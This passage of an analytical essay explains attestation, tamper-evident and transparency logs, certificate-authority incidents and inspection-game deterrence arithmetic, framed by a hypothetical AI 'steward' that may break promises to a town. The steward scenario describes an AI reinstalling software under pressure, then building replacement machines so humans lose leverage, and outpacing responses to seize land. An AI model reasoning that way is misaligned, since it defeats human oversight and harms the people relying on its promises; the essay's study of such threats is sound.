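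Refusal can be powerful when the relying party is equipment. A power station could ignore commands from any computer that fails attestation. If trucks did the same, a steward running unapproved software couldn't use them. But the steward owns the trucks, so it could replace the part that rejects its commands.

*RFC 9334* goes further in one example, in which a timer in protected hardware forces a machine to restart in a known good state unless the timer regularly receives fresh, favourable attestation results. Chips that disable themselves unless they regularly receive permission would work on the same principle.

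Suppose the steward's main data centre is beside the town and 200 residents maintain its cooling plant. The steward would need four months to build machines to replace them. The council announces that the crews will work only on days when every registered truck attests that it is running the approved software, which blocks any passenger trip the town hasn't signed. One day, three trucks report a different fingerprint and six don't respond. The council counts a missing response as a failed attestation and keeps the crews at home.

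Within a week the steward would have to shut down half its computers. It blames a faulty update, reinstalls the approved software on all nine trucks, and the crews go back to work. The crews could have gone on strike without attestation, but they might not have known they had a reason to until the trucks were in the square. Attestation let them act while they could still refuse. Even so, the steward could have cut off their food and waited to see who gave in first. It also now has good reason to start building the replacement machines.

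Four months later those machines are running the cooling plant. The same nine trucks fail the same check, and the laboratory sends the council the same signed result. The council keeps the crews at home and the gate shut, but the data centre runs as usual and the trucks drive through the gate. The warning still has some value, because a few families can leave during the night and the council can ask the neighbouring city for help. But the steward loses nothing when the town refuses to cooperate, so the town can no longer make it reinstall the approved software or even answer the laboratory's challenges.

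## Audit logs and transparency logs: recording conduct and exposing changes

A truck running approved software can still carry out an unlawful order, so the residents also need to know which orders the steward gives. An audit log is a chronological record of what a system did, kept for later inspection. If the steward stores the log on its own computers, it can delete an order after the residents complain about it. Engineers can make the log tamper-evident by structuring the entries so that outsiders can detect such a change.

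### Chaining the entries together

The simplest arrangement is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it. The toy hash function from the power-cut example, which keeps the remainder of a square divided by 97, is enough to show how it works. Suppose the steward's first three orders have the codes 12, 30 and 45:

1. The square of 12 is 144, which leaves a remainder of 47.
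2. The steward puts 47 in front of the second code to make 4730. The square of that leaves 44.
3. The steward puts 44 in front of the third code to make 4445. The square of that leaves 95.

The residents write down 95, the head of the chain. If the steward later changes the first code to 13, the three hashes become 72, 85 and 81, and the new head, 81, doesn't match the residents' note. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different history that leads to the same head. A single 32-byte SHA-256 fingerprint is therefore enough to detect a change to any order before it.

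The protection depends on that note, because the steward can quickly recompute the whole chain, and the altered version will look valid to anyone who never saw the old head. Someone who saved the head on Monday also can't detect a change to Tuesday's orders.

Sometimes a machine has to keep its own log because no outsider is there to record events. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered an untrusted machine that an attacker might capture. The machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted computer elsewhere has a copy. The machine uses the key to compute a short code for each log entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An attacker who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, the attacker can't recover the eleven o'clock key or forge the codes made with it. The trusted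 computer can run the hash forwards from the first key and check every code. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee had described this kind of protection in 1997 and named it forward integrity.

Nobody can rely on what the machine records after noon, because the attacker has the current key. Forward integrity therefore suits an honest operator that fears a break-in. For example, if an AI company lost control of one of its systems, the entries up to that moment could survive and show how it happened. Unlike the attacker who arrives at noon, the steward has run the logging machine from the start and could have kept a copy of the first key.

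*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a way to audit a logger that nobody trusts. Auditors repeatedly challenge the logger to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. The method protects events recorded before the logger turned dishonest, even if the auditors don't know when that happened. Earlier cryptographic methods were too slow for this, but Crosby and Wallach reported that theirs could record more than 1,750 events a second and answer more than 8,000 audits a second.

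### Checking a million entries with twenty hashes

To confirm that an old order is still in a hash chain, a resident has to redo every hash after it. Crosby and Wallach avoided this by arranging the hashes in a tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a technical specification for logs of website certificates, use almost the same design. It is a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, and relies on the same repeated hashing that lets a developer commit to a model's weights. The steward hashes each order, then hashes neighbouring results together in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. With seven orders, the tree looks like this, where "3–4" means the hash that covers orders 3 and 4:

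```
                  root
               /        \
            1–4          5–7
           /   \        /   \
        1–2    3–4    5–6    7
        / \    / \    / \
       1   2  3   4  5   6
```

Suppose a resident has a copy of order 4 and the root, and wants to know whether the order is in the log. The steward sends her an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: 3, 1–2 and 5–7. She hashes order 4 herself and combines the result with 3 to get 3–4. She combines that with 1–2 to get 1–4, and then with 5–7 to get a root. If this matches the root she already had, order 4 is in the log.

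A consistency proof shows that the steward has only added to the log. Suppose the resident first saved the root when the log held three orders, so that root combined hash 1–2 with hash 3. The steward now sends her hashes 1–2, 3, 4 and 5–7. She combines the first two and gets the root she saved. Then she uses the same four hashes to build 3–4, 1–4 and the new root. Because both roots are built from the same 1–2 and 3, the first three orders can't have changed.

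Doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. A million entries need 20 levels, so an inclusion proof contains about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. For a billion orders, an inclusion proof would still be under a kilobyte, so a resident could check the log on an old phone with room for less than a thousandth of it.

A transparency log is a public log of this kind. The operator can only add entries, and anyone can check that the log is consistent. The operator signs each new root together with the number of entries, producing a signed tree head. If the steward signs a tree head and later can't produce a matching log, the signature is evidence against it.

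### Orders that never enter the log

These proofs cover only entries that somebody made. If the steward sends the trucks by radio and writes nothing down, every inclusion and consistency proof will still pass. The residents may see trucks in the square and find no matching order in the log, which is evidence of an omission. But if the steward quietly told a pumping station to skip its maintenance, the residents would have nothing to compare with the log.

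The best remedy is to make the trucks ignore any order that isn't in the public log. Their software could require an inclusion proof with each order, and the town could use remote attestation to check that the trucks run that software. The steward could still rebuild the trucks to accept unlogged orders, but that would be a second breach, and an attestation might reveal it.

A busy log can't easily add every entry to its tree immediately, so logs for website certificates first return a signed promise to add the entry within a set period. Laurie and colleagues calculate that someone could use a wrongly issued certificate for up to twice that period before outsiders could find it, or two days if the limit is 24 hours. If the trucks accepted a promise instead of an inclusion proof, the steward could empty the town before its order appeared in the log.

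A log also doesn't guarantee that its entries are clear. The steward could enter "carry out plan 7", or just the fingerprint of an order, and the tree would preserve either one unchanged. The town would need a rule about what an entry must contain, and someone to read the entries.

### Split views and witnesses

The steward can also create a split view by keeping two logs. It shows the town a tree containing the order to move it, and shows a neighbouring city a tree in which the same entry is a delivery of flour. Each tree only grows, so both receive valid consistency proofs. When the town asks for help, the city checks its own copy and finds no such order.

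Readers in the two places can expose the trick by comparing signed tree heads. If they hold two heads for the same number of entries with different roots, the steward has signed two incompatible histories and can't claim the town invented one. Engineers call this exchange gossip. It works only if the readers can reach one another, and the steward may run the network between them. Laurie and colleagues leave the method of comparison undefined and conclude that users have to treat a certificate log as a trusted third party.

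Independent witnesses carry out the comparison routinely. A witness is an organisation that keeps a copy of the last tree head it signed. When the log's operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old. The residents refuse any tree head that lacks enough witness signatures.

Suppose there are ten witnesses and the residents require seven signatures. Two conflicting heads would need fourteen signatures, so at least four witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never signs both, so the steward would have to corrupt at least four. Requiring nine signatures would raise that number to eight, but the steward could then freeze the log by cutting off any two witnesses instead of four.

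Witnesses don't have to read or judge the orders, so a university or a library in another country could do the work cheaply. But ten witnesses are no better than one if the steward secretly runs them all, and even honest witnesses confirm only that everybody sees the same log.

### Why website certificates have public logs

The fullest working example of a transparency log protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site. The signature comes from a certificate authority, a company or public body that is supposed to check who controls the site. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, called a root store, and generally accepts a certificate for any website from any authority on the list. One careless authority can therefore let an impostor pose as almost any website.

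In the summer of 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. The first false certificate dates from 10 July, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, and investigators eventually found 531. Someone used one for Google to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Browsers often check with the authority that a certificate is still valid, and DShield's *DigiNotar audit* reports that about 300,000 internet addresses sent such a query about the Google certificate between 4 and 29 August, more than 99% of them from Iran. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the authorities.

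DigiNotar had audit logs, but the intruder controlled all eight of its certificate servers and altered log files to hide the intrusion, as SecurityWeek reported from the final investigation. Because parts of the logs were missing, DigiNotar did not know which certificates its servers had issued. Browser makers had no complete list of the false certificates, so they couldn't block them individually. They had to blacklist everything the company had issued, according to *DigiNotar (2011)* from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011.

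Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) calls the break-in a wake-up call that motivated Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that several organisations run independently. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to the logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is its promise to publish the entry.
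3. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. When someone visits the website, the browser looks for timestamps from at least two logs and rejects the certificate if they are missing.
5. Website owners, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates they never asked for.

The fourth step deals with omission. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but it will be of little use against anyone whose browser requires timestamps. Requiring timestamps from two logs also makes it harder for an authority and a log to conspire.

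These steps don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate. Laurie and colleagues say that how the owner should respond to one is "beyond the scope of this document", but they mention two options. The owner can ask the authority to revoke the certificate, though the authority may refuse. The owner can also ask whoever maintains a root store to remove the authority, which doesn't require the authority's consent.

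### How browser makers removed Symantec

On 14 September 2015, an authority belonging to the security company Symantec issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. It was an "extended validation" certificate, which involves stricter identity checks, and Chrome had required authorities to log such certificates since January. Google's *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015) says the company found the draft through logs run by Google and by the authority DigiCert. Symantec had created it during an internal test, and it was valid for one day. Google had no reason to think users were at risk.

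Symantec then investigated itself and disclosed 23 test certificates affecting five organisations. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) reports that Google found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec admitted to a further 164 certificates covering 76 domains, along with 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Outsiders had used a partial public record to show that the company's account was incomplete. Google told Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and demanded an explanation of how it had missed the additional certificates.

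In January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla forum pointed out more questionable certificates. An investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known about their security weaknesses for some time. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes this as part of a pattern lasting several years. After long public debate, Google and others agreed on a plan in July, and Google announced the details in September.

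Chrome withdrew its trust in stages so that websites had time to buy new certificates. As Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* explains, Chrome first stopped accepting certificates issued on the old Symantec systems after 1 December 2017. In April 2018, it stopped accepting those issued before 1 June 2016, the date from which Google had required Symantec to log every new certificate. Chromium considered these older certificates the riskiest. Starting in October, Chrome gradually rejected the rest and showed visitors a full-page warning instead of the website. Symantec had meanwhile announced that it would sell its certificate business to DigiCert rather than rebuild its systems to meet the browser makers' requirements.

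### Entrust and the removals of 2025

Google later removed authorities for repeated failures rather than a single dramatic one. On 27 June 2024, it announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest authorities. It cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress after publicly disclosed incidents. The cut-off came at the end of 11 November 2024. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, made a similar decision. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces Entrust's difficulties with Mozilla and other root stores back to 2020.

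On 30 May 2025, Google announced that it would do the same to the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom and the Hungarian company Netlock, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025. It gave nearly identical grounds, citing a pattern of failures over the previous months and years.

The logs help Chrome apply these cut-offs. Chrome dates a certificate by its earliest timestamp from the logs, because the authority could backdate the certificate itself. If that timestamp is after the deadline, Chrome rejects the certificate. Earlier certificates continue to work, so existing websites can stay online while the authority loses future sales.

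Entrust disputed that it had put anyone in danger. Its chief executive told customers that there had been "no security implications to the events that led to this distrust event", according to *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*, a blog post by the security vendor Red Sift. Google's policy lets it remove a certificate authority without proof of harm if Google decides that the benefits to Chrome's users don't outweigh the risk of keeping it. That lets Google act before a disaster, but it gives a private company a great deal of power over other companies, including competitors, since Google runs its own certificate authority.

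This power has some limits. Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple maintain their own root stores, and an employer can configure its computers to trust an authority that Chrome rejects. When Google acted against Entrust, it noted that Apple's rules kept the change from applying to Chrome on iPhones. Entrust could no longer issue its own certificates that Chrome would accept, but it stayed in the market by arranging to supply its customers with certificates from another authority, SSL.com, as Cloudflare reported.

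### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

In September 2025, people on a technology forum noticed unauthorised-looking certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to find websites. A device sends the service a name such as example.com and receives the numerical address to connect to. An impostor who intercepted this traffic could see which sites people visit and send them to fake ones.

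Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued twelve such certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. It said it had been running internal tests and had entered the address by mistake. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't find out about them until more than eighteen months after the first was issued.

Cloudflare runs a log itself and sells a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates. It admits that it failed to monitor its own address. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because it had no good way to filter out the large number of legitimate certificates. Outsiders reported the problem on 2 September and again early the next day, but Cloudflare's staff misjudged both reports. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team later on 3 September.

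The response was much faster than the detection. Cloudflare notified Fina and Microsoft at 12:16 that day. By 21:27 Microsoft had said it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last ones early the next morning. Three of the twelve were still valid when Cloudflare began its investigation. Fina had already revoked the other nine, some within minutes and others after several weeks.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it couldn't rule out misuse completely because it couldn't verify Fina's statement that the private keys had never left Fina's control and no longer existed. Cloudflare also considers the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most software that looks up addresses does not, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked in some programs.

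Outsiders had spotted what Cloudflare missed, which is an advantage of a public record over a private one. But a log with millions of entries can contain clear evidence that nobody reads. The town would face the same problem if the steward buried one order among a million deliveries. The residents would need software to search the log, and they couldn't safely use software supplied by the steward.

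### The dispute over Article 45

Fina's mistake never affected people using Chrome, Firefox or Apple's software with the default settings, because their makers had not included Fina in their root stores, although Microsoft had included it in its own. Critics of an EU law had feared it would take away browser makers' freedom to choose which certificate authorities to trust.

In 2021, the European Commission proposed changes to eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identity and trust services. The revised Article 45 would require browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates and display the identity information in them. These certificates name the person or organisation behind a website and come from authorities that EU governments supervise. The Commission wanted people to be able to see who they were dealing with online. It also had reason to object to a handful of companies,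 most of them American, deciding which European authorities browsers would trust.

In November 2023, hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft, and Mozilla and several civil liberties groups opposed it too. They thought the text would stop browser makers from imposing stricter security rules than the EU's, or from removing an approved authority without a government's agreement. A government could then press an authority it supervised to issue a false certificate for an email service, and use it to read people's messages. The certificate might appear in a public log, and Google might see it within the hour, but Chrome would have to keep trusting the authority that issued it. Some critics also feared that browsers would be unable to require certificates to be logged.

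The Commission replied that the critics had misread the proposal. It said the duty to recognise these certificates concerned only the display of a website owner's identity, and browser makers would remain free to decide how to encrypt connections and which keys to trust for that purpose. A website can separate the two functions by using an ordinary certificate to secure the connection and a second, qualified one to show its owner's name.

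The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, passed in April 2024 and kept the duty to recognise qualified certificates and show the identity data. A recital supports the Commission's reading by preserving browser makers' freedom to secure web traffic with the technology they think best. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. However, the articles forbid mandatory requirements for qualified certificates beyond those in the regulation.

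Article 45a allows a browser maker to take immediate precautionary measures against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the certificates' loss of integrity. It must then explain its actions in writing to the Commission, the national supervisor, the certificate authority and the certificate's owner. The supervisor investigates, and if it decides not to withdraw the certificates' qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

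This would probably have been enough against DigiNotar, where the breach was obvious and the Dutch government withdrew its trust. It fits the Entrust case less well, because Google acted on years of poor compliance rather than a breach affecting identified certificates. If the Commission's reading is correct, Google could still stop trusting such an authority to secure connections. If the critics are right, a government supervisor would make the final decision, and the browser maker would have to make its case with the same public logs it already uses.

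Symantec had a strong reason to accept Google's terms in 2017, since few websites would pay for a certificate that sends Chrome users to a warning page, and Symantec could not change Chrome's root store itself. Rejecting Symantec was practical for Google because websites could buy certificates from many other authorities. The evidence in the logs would have mattered far less if Symantec had also made the browsers. The steward is in that position because it controls the trucks, and witness signatures on the log would not stop them, however many there were.

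## When detection deters: the argument and its arithmetic

The limits of witness signatures suggest that no evidence of any kind can protect the town unless somebody has power over the steward. That conclusion follows from five premises, each open to objection.

### The argument in five premises

1. A promise that its maker wants to break protects people only if something prevents the breach, deters it or remedies it.
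2. Evidence of a breach does none of these by itself.
3. Evidence therefore protects people only through somebody's reaction to it.
4. The reaction must cost the promisor more than it gains, or undo the harm, and it must come in time.
5. Anyone who can do this to the promisor has rival power, which means a capacity outside the promisor's control to impose a loss on it or deny it what it wants.

If all five are true, a promisor that nobody can hurt or obstruct can break its promise openly. The American strategist Fred Iklé made much the same point about arms control treaties in 1961.

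The first premise covers only promisors that want to break their word. A steward that doesn't want to move the town would leave it in place even if nobody kept a log, so the argument doesn't apply to that steward. But the residents may not know which kind of steward they have.

One objection to the second premise is that exposure is itself a penalty. Some people would rather lose money than have their neighbours know they lied, and an AI system might have a similar aversion. Lawmakers rarely rely on exposure alone. Becker (1974) observes that societies generally consider conviction insufficient punishment and add a further penalty. But this is evidence about human offenders and doesn't settle how much exposure would matter to an AI system.

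The third premise doesn't specify who reacts. The promisor itself could react, for example if the steward learns from the log that it sent the trucks in error. The evidence then helps the town without any enforcer. A device the steward can't control could also react by imposing a penalty automatically.

Protection may be partial, although the fourth premise makes it sound all-or-nothing. A penalty too small to save the most valuable town might still save the others, because the steward has less to gain from moving them. Several weak parties might also impose a large enough loss by acting together.

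As defined, the "rival power" in the fifth premise doesn't have to be an army or a second AI system as strong as the first, but the usual complaint is that the term suggests one. The 200 residents who maintained the cooling plant had rival power for four months, even though they could never have defeated the steward in a fight. However, such a broad definition makes the premise true almost automatically. The real disagreement is about whether anyone would still have this kind of power over a very capable AI system, and how much they would need.

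### Gain, detection and loss

For a single breach with no later dealings, the promisor does better to comply if

g ≤ p × L

Here g is what the steward gains from the breach, p is the chance that others detect it, and L is the loss they impose if they do. Say the town's land is worth 10 to the steward, in whatever units it cares about. If L is 40, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If L is 20, the chance has to be 50%, and if L is 10, detection has to be certain. If L is 8, the steward takes the land however good the evidence is.

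L measures how much worse off the steward is when others catch it than when it gets away with the breach. If the neighbouring cities make it return the land and pay a fine of 10, L is 20, but if they only fine it, L is 10. L must also account for the chance that nobody acts. If the cities could impose a loss of 30 but have only a one in four chance of agreeing to do so, L is the average loss, 7.5.

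The inequality is a simple version of Becker's model of crime, in which people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of the same time and resources. Becker thought this removed the need for a special theory of the criminal mind. Some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, even if their basic motives are the same. Likewise, a steward that wants the land and has little to lose would move the residents even if it didn't hate them.

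A government that catches few offenders can compensate with harsher sentences. The town has the opposite problem. Cryptography can bring p close to 1, where better evidence can raise it little further, but the residents may have no way to raise L. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe changing the chance of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment, but they were dealing with offenders whom the state could certainly punish.

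The formula can also mislead when a penalty makes an obligation seem optional. *SoK* (Azouvi and Hicks, 2019), a survey of game theory in computer security, describes an experiment in which a nursery began fining parents who collected their children late. The parents treated the fine as a charge for extra childcare and came even later, and they didn't return to their old habits when the nursery dropped it. A steward that had felt bound by its promise might similarly decide that it may move a town as long as it accepts a small agreed penalty, though nobody knows whether an AI system would react as those parents did.

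### When getting caught costs too little

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. One side has promised to follow some rules and may want to break them, while the other has limited means of checking. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field grew out of arms control work in the 1960s and later spread to areas such as auditing and environmental monitoring.

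*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on Munich public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, a passenger gains nothing on average from dodging the fare once inspectors check one trip in twenty. If the fine were €3, inspectors would have to check every trip. If it were €2, passengers would have no financial reason to buy a ticket even if every trip were checked.

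Some passengers in the model still dodge the fare when the fine is high. If everyone paid, the checks would bring in no fines, so the company would cut them back and dodging would become worthwhile again. The two sides settle where the share of dodgers equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a €60 fine, that is one passenger in thirty if a check costs €2, and one in three thousand if it costs two cents. Cheap cryptographic checks could reduce breaches in the same way, provided the fine is large enough and someone can collect it.

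Avenhaus then considers a country that has signed an arms control treaty. It gains d if it cheats undetected and suffers a sanction b if inspectors catch it. It complies if the chance of detection is greater than d ÷ (b + d). With a gain of 10 and a sanction of 40, the chance has to be above 20%. If the gain stays the same but the sanction falls to 10, the chance has to be above 50%, and with a sanction of 1 it has to be above about 91%.

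Those figures apply only if a country caught cheating loses what it gained. If it keeps the gain of 10 and suffers a sanction of 1, it comes out 9 ahead even when the inspectors catch it every time.

False alarms make deterrence harder, because a promisor can be punished even when it complies. Suppose the steward would lose 22 if the cooling crews went on strike, and a breach that gains it 10 has a 50% chance of triggering a strike. The expected loss from a breach is 11, so the steward complies. If the crews also strike by mistake 10% of the time when the steward complies, it loses 2.2 on average even then. Breaking the promise now adds only 8.8 to its expected losses, which is less than the gain. Digital signatures reduce this problem, but they help less with ambiguous signs, such as a truck that fails to answer the laboratory because its radio is broken.

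An inspector can also run out of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer visits than days to cover. The other side can count the visits and keeps whatever it has already taken, like a thief collecting nuclear material for a bomb.

In the simplest case, an inspector can make one visit over two days, and a thief gains 1 from a successful theft and loses 1 if caught. The inspector does best to visit on the first day with a probability of one third. A thief who steals that day gains 1 with a probability of two thirds and loses 1 with a probability of one third, for an average gain of one third. Waiting gives the same average gain, because one time in three the inspector will have already visited and the thief can steal safely on the second day. If the inspector can commit to this plan in advance, the thief behaves as long as the visit remains,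 but steals on the second day if the inspector has already used it.

The town's log can cover every day, so the residents don't have to ration their checks. But the cooling crews' leverage did run out, and the steward knew in advance when it would. Von Stengel also assumes that the game ends when the inspector catches a violation, which fits a thief who then comes under much tighter surveillance. The town can't assume that the steward will stop once the residents prove a breach.

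### Cryptography for cheaters who fear exposure

Some cryptographic protocols for secure computation rely on the same kind of deterrence. Secure computation lets parties work out a joint result without showing one another their private data. For example, two towns might use it to learn which has the larger food reserve without revealing how much either has.

Cryptographers traditionally designed these protocols for one of two opponents. A semi-honest party follows the instructions but tries to learn what it can from the messages, while a malicious party may do anything. Protocols that protected against malicious parties were much slower. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed an intermediate opponent that will cheat if it expects to get away with it. They thought this described many companies and institutions that "cannot afford the embarrassment, loss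 of reputation, and negative press" that come with being caught.

Their protocols guarantee a minimum chance of catching any attempt to cheat, called the deterrence factor, which serves as p in the inequality. In one protocol, the first party prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation. The second party opens all but one at random to check that they are correct, then uses the remaining copy. With three copies, a single false one escapes inspection a third of the time. The first party could also cheat while the two exchange their inputs, which lowers the guaranteed chance of detection to one half. With ten copies and stronger protection for the inputs, it rises to about 90%.

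Aumann and Lindell stress that a cheater may still succeed. In the strongest version of their definition, a cheater who gets caught learns nothing about the other party's data. They compare the weaker alternative to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. A protocol can withhold information that it hasn't yet released, but it can't withhold the town's land, which the steward occupies whether or not the log records the breach.

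Under this scheme, a victim who detects cheating may be unable to convince anyone else, because the victim could have made up the record of the exchange. Asharov and Orlandi point out in *Calling out Cheaters* that the scheme might therefore not deter a powerful company dealing with an ordinary citizen, since nobody would believe the citizen without proof. They added public verifiability, which means that when the citizen catches the company cheating, the protocol produces a certificate that anyone can check.

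If both sides only signed every message, a company that saw it was about to be caught could stop replying. The protocol prevents this by making the company supply signed answers to all the possible challenges without ever learning which one the citizen has chosen. The citizen can read only the answer to that challenge. The certificate must also keep the citizen's private data secret, and the citizen must not be able to forge one against an honest company.

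Asharov and Orlandi calculate how high the deterrence factor has to be. They compare what a party gets from honesty (U<sub>h</sub>), successful cheating (U<sub>c</sub>) and failed cheating (U<sub>f</sub>). Honesty is the better choice if the chance of detection is greater than

(U<sub>c</sub> − U<sub>h</sub>) ÷ (U<sub>c</sub> − U<sub>f</sub>)

This is g ÷ L, so the condition is the same as the earlier one. Public proof helps here by increasing the loss, because more people can react. Suppose honesty is worth 0 to the company and successful cheating is worth 10. If the company ends up at −2 when only the citizen knows, the chance of detection has to be above 83% to deter cheating. If it ends up at −30 when everybody knows, the chance only has to be above 25%.

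Asharov and Orlandi assume that a failed attempt leaves the cheater worse off than honesty would have. Without that assumption, the formula may not give a valid probability. Suppose the steward ends up at 4 after its breach becomes public, because it keeps the land but loses some trade. The required chance of detection is then 10 ÷ 6, or 167%. If nobody can impose any loss, the steward ends up at 10 whether or not it is caught, and the formula divides by zero.

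The assumption has also carried over to AI. Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021), in *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, consider a company that commits to a certified model and later answers users' questions in a secure computation. The company may have good reason to switch models. In one test, changing a single parameter made a fair model unfair but more accurate. Their most practical check catches a switch just under half the time and ran up to 60 times faster than one based on a standard hash function. They argue that this weaker guarantee is enough because the company depends on its users for profit. To deter a switch, losing those users has to cost the company slightly more than twice what it gains from switching.

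Fujita, Koshiba and Yasunaga (2021), in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries*, note that the earlier work on covert adversaries leaves out what happens after detection. They study messages sent over several channels, some of which an attacker controls. If the attacker doesn't fear detection, no protocol can guarantee perfect delivery once it controls half the channels, even if the sender and receiver also have a public channel that nobody can alter. But against a "timid" attacker, which worries about losing its channels if someone notices the tampering, they can guarantee delivery using the public channel even if the attacker controls all the other channels but one.

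In the model, security is impossible if one attacker controls every channel, but possible if several attackers split the channels and each wants the others caught. Detection in this model can therefore restrain even an attacker that controls almost everything.

### Repeated dealings and the floor under punishment

The steward will deal with the same cities for years, so they can respond to a breach by cooperating less from then on. This gives them more leverage than a single penalty would. The steward does better to keep its promise if

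g ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × p × (v<sub>c</sub> − v<sub>p</sub>)

In this formula, v<sub>c</sub> is what the steward gets in each period while it complies, and v<sub>p</sub> is what it gets in each period under punishment. The punishment gap is v<sub>c</sub> − v<sub>p</sub>. The weight on the future, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. If δ is 0.9, losing 1 in every future period is equivalent to losing 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 today. In general, this total is δ ÷ (1 − δ).

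The table shows the most valuable breach that each punishment gap can deter when δ is 0.9. Taking the town's land is still worth 10.

| Punishment gap | Detection certain | Detection half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 (deters) | 9 (fails) |
| 1 | 9 (fails) | 4.5 (fails) |
| 0 | 0 (fails) | 0 (fails) |

Evidence helps most in the top row. The cities have the same power in both columns, but the town keeps its homes only if the log is reliable. In the second row, even perfect evidence is not quite enough, and in the third it has no effect.

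The gap has a limit, because v<sub>p</sub> can't fall below what the promisor can secure for itself whatever others do. For example, the steward might get 12 per period while a neighbouring city sells it precision parts, and 10 if it has to use its own cruder ones. If the city has no other way to hurt it, the largest possible gap is 2. If the steward improves its factory enough to get 11 without the city, the limit falls to 1. Once it can make equally good parts, the limit is zero, and the city can no longer deter it by refusing to sell. Better defences have the same effect if the city's leverage is its ability to damage something the steward needs.

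The calculation also assumes that the punishment never ends. The city loses income when it stops selling parts, so it may want to start again soon. If the steward expects sales to resume after five periods, a gap of 2 deters only breaches worth up to about 7.4, even with certain detection.

A patient promisor looks easier to deter. If δ is 0.99, a permanent loss of 1 per period counts as 99 instead of 9, so a gap of just over 0.1 would deter a single gain of 10. An AI system that expected to operate for centuries might be this patient, and the cities would then need very little leverage.

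But a breach can also bring a lasting gain. If the land yields 1 in every period, starting immediately, it is worth 10 when δ is 0.9 and 100 when δ is 0.99. A punishment gap of 1 can deter breaches worth up to 9 in the first case and 99 in the second, so it falls just short in both. Patience therefore helps the cities deter a breach that would bring a quick gain, but not one that would bring the steward a lasting gain.

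### Responding in time

Quick detection can make up for a weak penalty if it also stops the violation. Avenhaus considers a country whose gain from cheating grows until inspectors catch it. Suppose cheating for a full year is worth 10, the penalty is 6, and a year-end inspection is certain to find any violation. With no other inspections, the country cheats all year and gains 4 after the penalty.

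One reliable inspection in the middle of the year makes cheating a net loss. If the country starts cheating in January, it gains 5 before inspectors catch it and then loses 6. If it waits until just after the visit, it again gains 5 over half a year and then loses 6. With a penalty of 4, no single inspection date would work, because the country would have at least half a year to cheat either before or after the visit, and would gain at least 5. The inspectors would have to come more often.

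By this reasoning, a log that reveals a breach within seconds should make even a tiny penalty sufficient. In Avenhaus's model, however, the violator stops gaining as soon as inspectors catch it. The steward goes on gaining until somebody makes it stop, so the time needed to respond counts as well. Others can undo a breach only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the breach is irreversible

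Suppose the steward's machines will finish demolishing the town six hours after the trucks arrive. The neighbouring city takes two hours to learn of the breach, three to decide whether to help, and five to get its own machines there, which is ten hours in total. A public log could cut the first step to a minute, but the city's machines would still arrive about two hours too late.

A later punishment can still deter a breach that nobody can undo. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates about three years after Google first found a false one. The delay didn't save Symantec, because it still needed Chrome's users. But if the steward seizes the city's parts factory on the night it moves the town, the city can no longer punish it. In that case, the city has to act before it loses the factory, even if it has given up on saving the houses.

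The city could save time by deciding in advance that a signed order to move the town will trigger a response. Its machines would then arrive after five hours and one minute, with almost an hour to spare. But the steward could read about the plan and send twice as many demolition machines, which would finish in three hours.

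## How shared evidence lets weaker parties act together

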